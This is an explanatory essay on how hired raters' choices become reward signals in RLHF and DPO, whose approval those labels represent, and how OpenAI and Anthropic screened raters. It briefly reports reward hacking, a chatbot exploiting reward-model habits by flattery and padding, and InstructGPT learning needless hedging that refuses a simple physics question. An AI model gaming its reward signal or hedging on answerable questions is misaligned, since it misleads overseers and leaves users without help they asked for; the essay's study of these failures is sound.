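# Hired raters as the judges in preference training, and the people they stand in for

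## How raters' choices become a training signal

Preference training is the stage in building a chatbot when people compare its answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they chose. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. A rater is a person the developer pays, usually through a contractor, to compare or score answers. Papers also call raters annotators, labelers, crowdworkers or AI trainers. Raters mostly judge answers to requests that other people wrote, and they follow the developer's instructions, but their choices stand in for the judgement of somebody else, such as the developer, the users or the public. How well they do so depends on many decisions about hiring, instructions and pay.

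Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Asked for the capital of Italy, this base model may well produce another quiz question, because quiz questions in its training text tend to come in rows, as *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, points out. The work that turns the predictor into an assistant is called post-training. Developers can write down the goal for some of this work, such as a correct sum or a program that runs, but for much of it nobody can. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. No formula settles that, so developers collect people's choices, since most readers can pick a poem and picking is much easier than writing a better one.

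### One request, from rater to reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that textbooks still start from, which produced OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Before the comparisons began, the contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.

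One of the paper's sample requests is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career." A customer types it into OpenAI's test page, and the model generates several answers. A rater later reads the request and the answers. The rater cannot tell whether an exhausted nurse or a bored accountant wrote the request, and cannot ask. OpenAI told its raters to infer the intent as best they could and to skip a request when the task was very unclear. The rater then ranks four to nine answers, which produces between six and 36 pairwise comparisons. Each comparison yields a preference label, the record that a rater chose one answer over another. OpenAI gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts.

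Nobody could hire enough raters to judge every answer the chatbot writes during training, so the developer builds a substitute. A reward model is a language model with its last layer, the one that picks words, swapped for one that outputs a single number. That number is the reward. Training adjusts it until the rewards reproduce the raters' choices as closely as possible, and the usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has some underlying strength and that choices reflect those strengths with noise. For answers A and B with rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater chooses A is

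$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}\right)$$

averaged over all the labels.

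Suppose the reward model currently gives career answer A a reward of 1.5 and answer B a reward of 0.7, a gap of 0.8. Since $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 69% of the time. If the rater does choose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, or about 0.37, and training widens the gap a little. If the rater chooses B, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, or about 1.17, and training pushes to narrow the gap a bit more than twice as strongly. If 100 raters judge this pair and 69 choose A, these pushes cancel and the gap stays at 0.8. The gap therefore reflects how often raters choose A and carries no direct information about how much better A is. With the same 69 to 31 split, it would be 0.8 whether the raters' preferences were weak or strong.

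The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so 101.5 and 100.7 give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.7, and a high reward doesn't show that an answer is good in any absolute sense. The differences must also add up. If A leads B by 0.8 and B leads a third answer C by 0.8, then A leads C by 1.6, and the model has to predict that 83% of raters will choose A over C. Real people's preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), which a single reward per answer can't represent. Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair as long as one remembers that it is an approximation.

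In the last step the raters are absent. The chatbot answers a fresh set of prompts, about 31,000 in InstructGPT's case, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. To stop the chatbot from wandering off into strange text that happens to score well, OpenAI subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model. What the algorithm maximizes, leaving aside an optional term that preserves older skills, is

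$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $\pi$ is the probability the current chatbot gives to that answer, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the probability under the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is.

This worked well by the measure OpenAI chose. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. But most of these raters were the same contractors whose choices had trained the model, so Ouyang and colleagues also tested new raters, who liked InstructGPT about as much. They then split the original raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of choices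 by raters they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the others. These results show that the raters' preferences carried over to other raters from the same vendors, but not that they carry over to the person who asked about a career.

The chatbot will exploit any habit the reward model picks up. *What Broke & Why* says such judges can be "flattered, padded, and fooled". In a milder case, InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball into a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied at length that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about uncertain matters. On this explanation, the raters rewarded hedging, the reward model generalized that preference, and the chatbot learned to hedge from it.

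A developer can also skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023, uses the same labels but trains the chatbot on them directly. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected answer. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again. The reward has become the amount by which training has raised the probability of an answer, on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by $\beta$. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta$ at 0.1 the implied chance of the rater's choice moves from 50% to about 53%. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run, and Lambert credits it with opening preference training to groups that could not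 afford the full pipeline. It does nothing about the quality of the labels. Whatever the raters got wrong goes straight into the chatbot.

### What the label leaves out

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes a preference label as "a weak but flexible statement about behavior". The label is weak because the loss uses only a request, two answers, and one bit recording which answer won.

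The first information lost is how strongly the rater preferred one answer. In Anthropic's early work on its Claude models, raters marked their choice on an eight-point scale from "A far better" to "B far better". Training then reduced this to a plain A or B, which Lambert notes is common. An arbitrary choice between two nearly identical answers therefore counts as much as a choice between a sound answer and a dangerous one. Ordinary DPO also gives every pair equal weight, though some variants add a margin to reflect the strength of the preference.

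The label also omits the rater's identity. About 40 contractors shared the work on InstructGPT, but to save money OpenAI had most comparisons judged by just one contractor each, so for those the data cannot show whether a colleague would have chosen the other answer. The label doesn't record time spent either, so a rater who checked both career answers line by line leaves the same record as one who skimmed the openings. It also leaves out the instructions raters received, and their effect would be hard to know even if they were included. Lambert lists it as an open question whether professional raters who are given a set of preferences to apply really apply them or fall back on their own values.

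A rater's choice also doesn't record the reason for it. The rater may have picked A because its advice was sound, because it was warmer, or because it had a neat numbered list. The reward model is trained only on the choice, so it learns to reward whichever features of the text predict it. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, question whether the choice even reflects a fixed worth of each answer. They argue that people often judge an answer against alternatives they can imagine and outcomes they anticipate. They report that a training method based on this view made consistent gains on mathematical reasoning tests and human preference data, which suggests that the usual interpretation of a label is a convenient assumption and that others may fit people better.

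The answer a rater chooses may still be bad. If both answers to a career question recommend quitting tomorrow without savings, the rater has to choose one, and the label will record it as the better of the two. That comparison can teach the model something useful, but it doesn't show that the chosen answer is good.

Developers can collect more than the rater's choice. OpenAI's raters also scored overall quality from 1 to 7 and flagged made-up facts, harmful advice and several other faults, though the reward-model loss uses none of this. Still, anyone collecting labels would benefit from storing the rater's identity, the time taken and the version of the instructions with each label, since this takes almost no effort and nobody can reconstruct those details a year later.

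### Whose approval

A principal is a person or body whose wishes the model is meant to serve. The candidates are the developer, a business customer that builds a product on the model, the user who types the request, and the public affected by the results. Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues openly describe whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. The raters made the choices, the researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about hard cases, and OpenAI's customers determined which requests the raters saw. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group towards the company's own networks. Principals' interests can also conflict. A business may want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want.

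Developers sometimes, in effect, name themselves as the party that raters stand in for. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says that post-training for its recent Claude models aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which Anthropic writes. A rater working towards that goal has a different job from one who is guessing what the career-changer would like, even if both see the same pair of answers.

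It also matters which kind of approval the developer wants. Actual approval is what a person gives with the time and knowledge they have, as when the career-changer reads the five ideas on the bus and taps the thumbs-up button. Informed approval is what the same person would give with more time, knowledge and reflection. The career-changer might prefer a different answer after trying the ideas for three months and finding that the dullest one worked.

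A preference label records the approval of a rater who is following instructions. The developer usually wants the approval of a principal, the person the rater stands in for, and often wants to know what that person would approve of if well informed. Differences between the two people in knowledge, stakes or time can make the rater's approval a poor substitute for the principal's, and the loss function has no term for any of these differences.

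### Human labels beside AI graders and automatic checks

Developers now also use training signals other than human choices, and for some skills these are the main ones. In mathematics and programming, they rely heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer matches the known one or code passes its tests. For other tasks, an AI model can compare responses in place of the rater. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI label less than a cent.

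Automatic checks and AI graders both have limits. Kim and colleagues point out that many realistic language tasks have no reliable automatic check, and they see growing reliance on human feedback for those tasks. The request about a career is one of them. AI graders can judge a wider range of tasks, but *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) warns that they can inherit the biases of the human raters they imitate. Researchers also still measure AI graders against people. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines an AI grader's bias as any difference between its probability of choosing an answer and the human probability.

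It is hard to say how much of the work humans still do at the leading companies. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about how they do it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could mean human labels, AI labels or both. The *Anthropic Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists both human annotation and synthetic data among the company's data sources. Lambert wrote in September 2026 that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He reports that AI labels often do about as well as human ones in academic experiments, yet the leading companies still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage and keep paying for it.

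## Deciding whose judgement the raters should supply

A developer that pays for preference labels has to decide what it wants raters to judge. "Which answer is better?" could mean better by the company's standards, better as a matter of fact, or better in the eyes of the people who will use the chatbot, and the same rater might choose differently in each case. Ouyang and colleagues gave several answers to the question "Who are we aligning to?", because the raters, the researchers, OpenAI's customers and the narrow group those customers came from had all influenced the data.

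Most of the raters were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They did paid work for a particular employer, and they often disagreed with each other. The customers sometimes had to consider their own end users, and they did not represent language model users in general, let alone everyone the models affect.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these people were the right source of preferences, and they thought it impossible to satisfy everyone at once. They suggested building models that different groups could steer towards their own values, although a model steered by one group would still affect people outside it. In one passage they describe aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and in another to the user's intention as the raters inferred it. These will often coincide, but a rater who thinks the user wants one answer and OpenAI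 wants another needs to know which to pick.

### How developers rank the principals

OpenAI now publishes rules for such conflicts in its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company set the order of authority in September 2025 as root, system, developer, user, guideline. A "developer" here is a business customer that builds on OpenAI's models. In the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), root rules are mostly prohibitions, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age. Developers may instruct the model within those limits, and users within the limits that the developer sets. Guidelines are defaults that context alone can override, so a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the default against swearing.

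OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI still has the most authority. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company sets the boundaries, business customers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and in practice.

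The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the businesses it calls operators, and users. Claude should trust them in roughly that order, though the ranking is not strict. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Under both companies' documents, the wider public is protected from harm but does not give instructions.

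A ranking like this can change which response a rater should choose. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to roast them, a request that generally outranks the default against abuse. A rater applying that ranking should pick the sharper roast even if they dislike insults. But the ranking helps only once the rater knows what each party wants, and it doesn't settle how much weight the rater's own judgement deserves.

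### Three roles for a rater

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto argues that raters can play three different roles and that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind. Coyne gives different advice for each. In the extension model, raters apply the developer's judgement to cases that the developer has no time to look at. In the evidence model, they tell the developer something it doesn't already know, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the authority model, they decide on behalf of the public, and their decision counts because of who they are rather than because they got the answer right.

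| What the rater supplies | Whom to hire | How to check the labels | Who prevails in a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension of the developer's judgement | People likely to judge as the developer would | Against labels the developer wrote, or by agreement between raters | The developer |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | By agreement between raters | Whoever has the better evidence |
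| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Not by agreement, and not against the developer's labels | The community, including its minorities |
| Authority on the public's behalf | A random, representative group | Not by agreement, and not against the developer's labels | The group, even if the developer disagrees |

Agreement between raters is a sensible check when they are all aiming at the same target, such as a company policy or a correct dose. It makes much less sense when the developer wants to know how opinion divides, because the disagreement is then part of the finding. Without either of the usual checks, the developer has to rely mainly on inspecting the quality of the sample.

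Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI's researchers described the preferences as their own and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. He classes Anthropic's early work on a helpful and harmless assistant as evidence because Anthropic let its raters interpret those two words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. That reading is less secure, since Anthropic said it did this to test its training techniques and may not have had a settled view of what the raters were for.

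Authority is the hardest role for raters to fill. Coyne accepts that a lone contractor has no standing to decide anything for the public. A group might acquire some if it is selected randomly or representatively, and so works as a "mini-legislature", and if the developer has consented to follow it. One objection is that raters can hardly have authority over the developer when they answer to it and it designs the whole process. Coyne replies that governments create agencies that then make decisions independently of them. The reply works in principle, but a company can end a labelling contract far more easily than a government can abolish a regulator, so a developer that claims to have handed over authority should be able to show what stops it from taking that authority back.

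### One disputed label

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot how to do a five-day water fast. The chatbot explains how and adds a line about seeing a doctor first. The developer considers the answer harmless, but seven of ten raters label it harmful.

If the raters are there to extend the developer's judgement, the seven are wrong and the developer overrules them. The split may show that the instructions need rewriting, but it gives the developer no reason to reconsider its view on fasting.

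If they are there as evidence about a fact, the developer does have to think again. Assume that each rater is right 70% of the time and that their errors are independent. Each vote for "harmful" then multiplies the odds of harm by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against divides them by the same amount. A developer who started out 90% sure that the answer was harmless, which means odds of 1 to 9 that it was harmful, should end up at

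$$\frac{1}{9}\times\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{7-3}\approx 3.3$$

or about a 77% chance that the answer is harmful. The independence assumption carries a lot of this. If the seven all picked up the same mistaken belief about fasting, their votes are worth little more than one vote. This is a good reason to hire for knowledge. Three doctors who agree, each right 90% of the time and making independent errors, would multiply the odds by 729, compared with about 30 for the ten raters.

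If the developer wants to know what the community regards as harmful, the best estimate is 70%, and Coyne would keep that figure rather than replace it with the label "harmful". But ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%.

If the ten were a representative group whose majority decision the developer had agreed to accept, the answer would count as harmful. The developer would have to train the chatbot to avoid that answer while still believing it harmless.

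The same ten labels can support "not harmful", "probably harmful", "harmful to most people" or "harmful because the group decided so". A developer that hasn't chosen the raters' role before collecting the labels can later pick whichever reading suits it. Coyne worries that a company may advertise its raters as independent experts or representatives while still overruling them. The raters then appear partly responsible for a harmful answer, although the company has kept nearly all the control.

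Coyne doesn't think developers can avoid this by mixing roles freely. Authority and extension contradict each other, since screening people for agreement with the developer removes the independence that gave them standing. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, which people obey both because it tends to find the truth and because of how the court selected it. Extension and evidence usually conflict, except when the developer's own preference is to follow the facts. That exception probably covers a good deal of real work. For example, a company that wants correct medical answers should hire for medical knowledge, even if it thinks of its raters as applying company policy.

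Coyne's main proposal is to ask different questions about different issues. For a fasting plan, doctors could judge whether it is medically safe, the developer's own trained raters could judge the tone, and a representative group could decide whether a chatbot should give adults such plans at all. Coyne assigns style to extension, because no fact settles it and the company has an interest in how its product talks. The correct dose of a medicine calls for evidence about facts, and offensive words in popular songs call for evidence about community views. Coyne assigns to authority the question of whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy even though the matter has a true answer. This last assignment is hard to accept. Nobody would poll the public on whether a chatbot should state the correct dose,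 and it isn't obvious why a fact should be treated differently once enough people dispute it.

Splitting the question also costs more, and somebody still has to decide how far a friendly tone can make up for a factual slip. Coyne concedes this, but points out that a single overall label already hides such a trade-off. He adds that one can also ask whether the weighting calls for extension, evidence or authority. That is true, but the choice is then about how to settle the weighting, and the developer will normally make it.

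### Asking the public

OpenAI's collective alignment work is the most developed attempt by a large company to involve the public. It grew out of a programme that, as Silicon Republic reported, awarded ten grants for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI". Early pilots had around 1,000 people review model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI admitted at the time that the pilots did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

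For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants ranked several answers to each of a set of synthetic requests from areas where people's values matter. They then rated six criteria that an answer might meet, each on a scale from -10 to 10. The sign showed whether they wanted the model to meet the criterion or avoid it, and the size showed how much they cared, which a plain preference label does not record. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but other participants did not see these.

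OpenAI found that participants largely agreed with the Spec, and it changed some passages where they disagreed. It credited several improvements in the September 2025 revision to this process. The participants influenced the Spec but had no authority over it in Coyne's sense, because OpenAI chose which disagreements to act on. OpenAI says that staff from across the company approve the final text and that public feedback is one of several inputs.

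In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) gave the public more authority. Their team, which included Anthropic researchers, collected principles from members of the public and trained a model on them. An AI grader, rather than a human rater, applied the principles to particular answers. Coyne sees that grader as extending the judgement of the public group rather than the company's. Human raters could do the same job if a representative group wrote or approved the rules and trained contractors applied them. The contractors would then not need to be treated as having the authority to make the rules.

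### Approval with more time and help

In 2014, Paul Christiano, later a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, asked what kind of approval an AI system should seek. In his essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, he imagines a person called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each option if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

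In Christiano's proposal, the approval that counts is that of Hugh, the person the agent Arthur works for. Hugh would rate the action itself, before knowing for certain how it will turn out. Arthur only predicts most of these ratings, so Christiano can allow the hypothetical Hugh a few hours for each decision, powerful computers, many assistants and even hindsight. He was wary of allowing much more time, because a person who thinks for a very long time may come out with different priorities. In a follow-up essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, he says more generally that the agent should do what its operator would consider good "upon reflection". He notes that a formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection". A labelling project also has to define both, which it does by deciding whom to hire and how long to give them.

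Ratings made with hindsight can encourage bad risks. Say Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the action that turns out best and 0 to the other, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for turning back, so it crosses. Christiano's remedy is for ratings to reflect how bad each outcome is. If a collapse scores 0, a safe crossing 1 and needless caution 0.995, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but turning back now has an expected rating just above 0.995, so Arthur turns back. A label that records only the winner works like the first scheme, so raters who know how events turned out and can only mark A or B could teach a chatbot to take such risks.

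A contractor in Hugh's place has to guess what a stranger wanted, whereas Hugh knows what he wants. The contractor also has only as much time as the job pays for, rather than the hypothetical few hours. Christiano also points out that Arthur acts only on what looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the quality of its decisions is limited by the less capable of the two. If a contractor is the judge, a surgeon who asks a technical question gets an answer limited by what the contractor could recognize as good.

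The biggest loss from using hired raters is probably that mistakes are harder to notice and correct. Christiano argued that approval-directed systems fail gracefully. If Hugh, the overseer, feels apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur, the agent, becomes half-hearted rather than hostile, and Hugh soon notices. But when a contractor rates superficially, it is the user who has to live with the results. The user's complaint has to reach the developer, who has to trace it to the labels and then correct people the user has never met. Hugh can also approve or reject a change of overseer, while nobody consults the users when a vendor replaces its raters.

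In the original essay, Christiano was least comfortable with systems that learn what Hugh approves of purely from examples, and he would not have wanted to use one where the stakes were high. A reward model learns this way. He later became more optimistic about the approach, but he still had in mind examples that came from Hugh.

### Whether delegation is enough

A developer might reply that people delegate all the time. If a clerk signs a contract within the company's rules, the company has to honour it, even if the director would have negotiated better terms. By the same reasoning, a label counts as the principal's approval as long as the principal wrote the rules, can correct the raters and accepts the result. OpenAI did all of this with InstructGPT. Similarly, under its Model Spec, OpenAI wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result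 in a particular case. Delegation also keeps responsibility in one place, which Coyne counts in favour of extension.

Approving a process is different from approving everything it produces. A head teacher who signs off on a marking scheme has not approved every grade. A developer that accepts raters who agree with it 75% of the time expects to disagree with one label in four, without knowing which ones. It has accepted those labels, but it would be odd to say it approves of them. Even when raters follow the developer's rules, the developer may disapprove of the result. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball and the pumpkin probably came in part from raters who followed OpenAI's own rule, yet the researchers listed the answer among the model's mistakes.

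The argument also applies only to the party that delegates its judgement. OpenAI can delegate its own judgement to a contractor, but not the user's. The user who asked for career ideas wrote no rules, can't correct any rater, and accepts the result only in the sense that they keep using the product.

A developer that delegates labelling and writes the instructions is responsible for the resulting labels, but this doesn't show that the principal would have chosen the same answers. How much that matters depends on the kind of error. A developer can reasonably accept scattered mistakes in order to get the work done. It is much harder to argue that it has accepted a steady slant towards, say, hedging or length if it didn't know about the slant.

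### Five conditions for a label to count

A label can therefore represent the principal's approval only if there is good reason to think the principal would have made the same choice. The failures above suggest what that requires.

1. The developer has selected a rater who is able to make this judgement in the principal's place. Someone with no medical training can't stand in for a doctor on a question of dose, and 40 contractors can't stand in for the public.
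2. The instructions faithfully describe what the principal wants. A careful rater with a bad rule will produce bad labels very consistently.
3. The rater has enough time and knowledge for the kind of approval that the developer is after. A quick look may be enough to predict a user's actual approval, but predicting informed approval takes longer.
4. The rater really pays attention. Hugh had all the time he needed and still rated superficially when he felt apathetic.
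5. The principal can see at least a sample of the labels, correct the mistakes, and have those corrections change later labels.

The first four conditions concern the rater's choice itself, and if any of them fails, the rater can easily choose differently from the principal. The fifth, correction, is how the principal finds out whether the other four hold. Without it, a single label might still match the principal's view, but nobody would have much reason to believe so. All five come in degrees, and how strictly to apply them should depend on the stakes. They matter far less for a choice between two goldfish poems than for a choice between two doses of a drug. Even a label that meets all five can differ from the principal's view, since two well-informed, attentive people can have different tastes.

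How a developer should correct ratings depends on the raters' role. If the raters extend the developer's own judgement, it can relabel a sample of their ratings and discuss the differences with them. If it wants to learn the community's views, it should correct an unrepresentative sample of people but leave their votes unchanged. If the group has the authority to decide, the developer mustn't overrule it, and the public would need some way to replace the group or reverse its decisions, which a survey of 1,000 people does not provide.

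Users are in the weakest position, because someone who asks about a career, for example, never sees the comparison a contractor makes on their behalf. For a small number of requests, a developer could show both answers to the users who made them and count how often they choose the same answer as the rater.

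## Choosing the raters

For most requests, a developer has to find people other than the user to judge the responses. It hardly matters who checks a sum, as long as they are careful, but for many other comparisons the choice of rater affects the label. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, cite work by Zhang and colleagues on two public sets of preference labels, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. So on more than a fifth of the examples, the label depended on whom the developer asked.

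Raters are selected at several points, but papers usually describe only the test that removes some applicants. Before the test, an advert reaches only some people, and only some of them apply. After it, the people with the most free time may end up doing most of the work.

### OpenAI's screening test

For InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted raters who would notice harmful text and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. Ouyang and colleagues assessed applicants in four ways.

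1. Flagging sensitive speech. The researchers marked which texts in a set could stir strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual, violent or political. They then measured how often each applicant agreed with them.
2. Ranking answers. Applicants ranked several answers to customers' requests by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own rankings.
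3. Writing. Applicants answered a few delicate requests, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment. Applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third. The researchers made the final choice by judgement, using anonymized results. OpenAI included the self-assessment because it said it could not legally hire contractors by demographic group. It hoped instead to build a team that could together spot offence against many groups. But an applicant's stated comfort with a topic measures confidence, and confident people can be wrong about what offends others.

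We can't tell how strict a 75% cutoff is without seeing the test. If half the comparisons are so easy that everybody agrees on them, an applicant who flips a coin on the other half will still score about 75%. If every comparison is a close call, the same score means agreeing with the researchers three times out of four, which selects much more strongly for people who share their opinions. Luck also matters more on a short test. With 50 comparisons, about one in five applicants whose true agreement rate is 70% would pass, and about one in five whose true rate is 80% would fail.

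The larger difficulty is that a test of agreement can't distinguish careless applicants from those with different views. Xu and colleagues separate annotation errors, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button, from human label variation, which is legitimate disagreement between people. An applicant who misread a political joke and one who understood it and found it harmless lose the same mark. The developer can reasonably reject both if it wants raters to extend its own judgement, but if it wants to learn what a community thinks, rejecting the second applicant excludes some of the views it needs.

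One remedy is to screen only on questions that have a definite answer, such as whether the applicant understood a passage. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of the public documents behind six families of models, reports that Meta did some of this for Llama 2 by testing applicants on grammar, reading comprehension and writing. But Meta also checked that their answers on sensitive topics matched its guidelines, so it was selecting for views as well as skill. Chalkidis adds that these tests may have applied only to the people who wrote example answers, not to those who compared answers.

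OpenAI sent its raters a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey, and 19 of the roughly 40 replied. Of those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi (four people each) and 17% American. Ouyang and colleagues put the share under 35 at 75% (it was 14 of the 19). Seventeen had a degree, and none had a doctorate. About half described their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, a figure that Chalkidis mistakes for where they lived. The survey gives some information about the team, but more than half didn't reply, and those who did may differ from those who didn't.

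The choice of raters also affects which requests get labeled. OpenAI generally told raters to skip requests that needed expertise they lacked, although some used a translation service to judge simple requests in languages they did not speak. A team with no nurses will therefore produce few labels on nursing questions, or uninformed ones. The finished labels would show no disagreement there, because the people who might have disagreed were not on the team.

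### Anthropic's selection by writing

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be better judges of its answers. Writing was quicker to assess than labels, because a researcher can form an opinion by reading a few conversations but has to redo the comparisons to check labels.

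Bai and colleagues began by inviting workers in the United States from Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, who held the site's "master" qualification. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep. They also hired people on Upwork after a similarly light check. They did not filter anyone by agreement, and when they measured it afterwards, workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. They hoped a varied crowd would give as much value for money as a smaller set of intensively checked labels.

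Anthropic's workers also wrote the requests. They chatted with the model, saw two possible replies at each turn and chose one. Because they wrote the questions themselves, they knew what the questions meant, which OpenAI's raters could not always know. But Anthropic's choice of raters also affected which questions were asked, and people who talk to a chatbot for pay may not ask what other people ask. This was a smaller risk for OpenAI, because raters wrote about a fifth of the requests behind its reward-model training data and customers wrote the rest.

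Good writers are not necessarily good fact-checkers. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check much, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. The researchers also tried MTurk workers from other countries and dropped them because the quality seemed considerably lower, judging from spot-checks rather than a systematic study. The checks looked at writing, presumably in English, so they could easily have favoured Americans for reasons that had little to do with how well people judged answers.

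Both companies published some facts about their raters, which allow a rough comparison.

| | InstructGPT raters who replied (19) | Anthropic, general workers (115) | Anthropic, select workers (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 45 or older | 16% | 39% | 11% |
| White | 32% | 82% | 68% |
| Degree or higher | 89% | 64% | 71% |

In Anthropic's figures, the share of people aged 45 or older falls from 39% among general workers to 11% among select ones. Nothing suggests that Anthropic wanted younger raters. It started from the most prolific workers, so spare time may have mattered as much as writing well. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 28 select workers. Still, it illustrates how selecting raters on other criteria can change their age mix. A developer can easily check for this by comparing the ages of accepted and rejected applicants.

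### Transfer to other raters

Ouyang and colleagues gave two pieces of evidence that other people shared the preferences of their 40 raters. First, new raters liked InstructGPT about as much as the original team did. Second, the researchers divided the team into five groups and trained reward models with one group left out. The models predicted 69.6% of the left-out group's choices and 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on. Two members of the team agreed 72.6% of the time, so a reward model could predict the choices of a rater it hadn't trained on almost as well as one rater could predict another's.

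That is a good result, and it rules out the worry that the reward model had merely memorized the quirks of particular people. But the test changes little about the raters except which individuals they are. Everyone in the left-out group had passed the same screening test, worked from the same instructions and had access to the same chat room, where researchers answered questions about hard cases.

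Suppose that 60% of people who ask for career advice prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer gentle ones. If the researchers prefer gentle answers, screening raters for agreement with them might leave a team in which 80% do too. If the team is then split into five groups that all lean the same way, a reward model trained on four of them will predict "gentle" and be right about 80% of the fifth. The experiment will look like a success, but the prediction is right about only 40% of the people who ask for advice. No way of splitting the team could reveal this, because the people who would have shown the error aren't in any of the groups.

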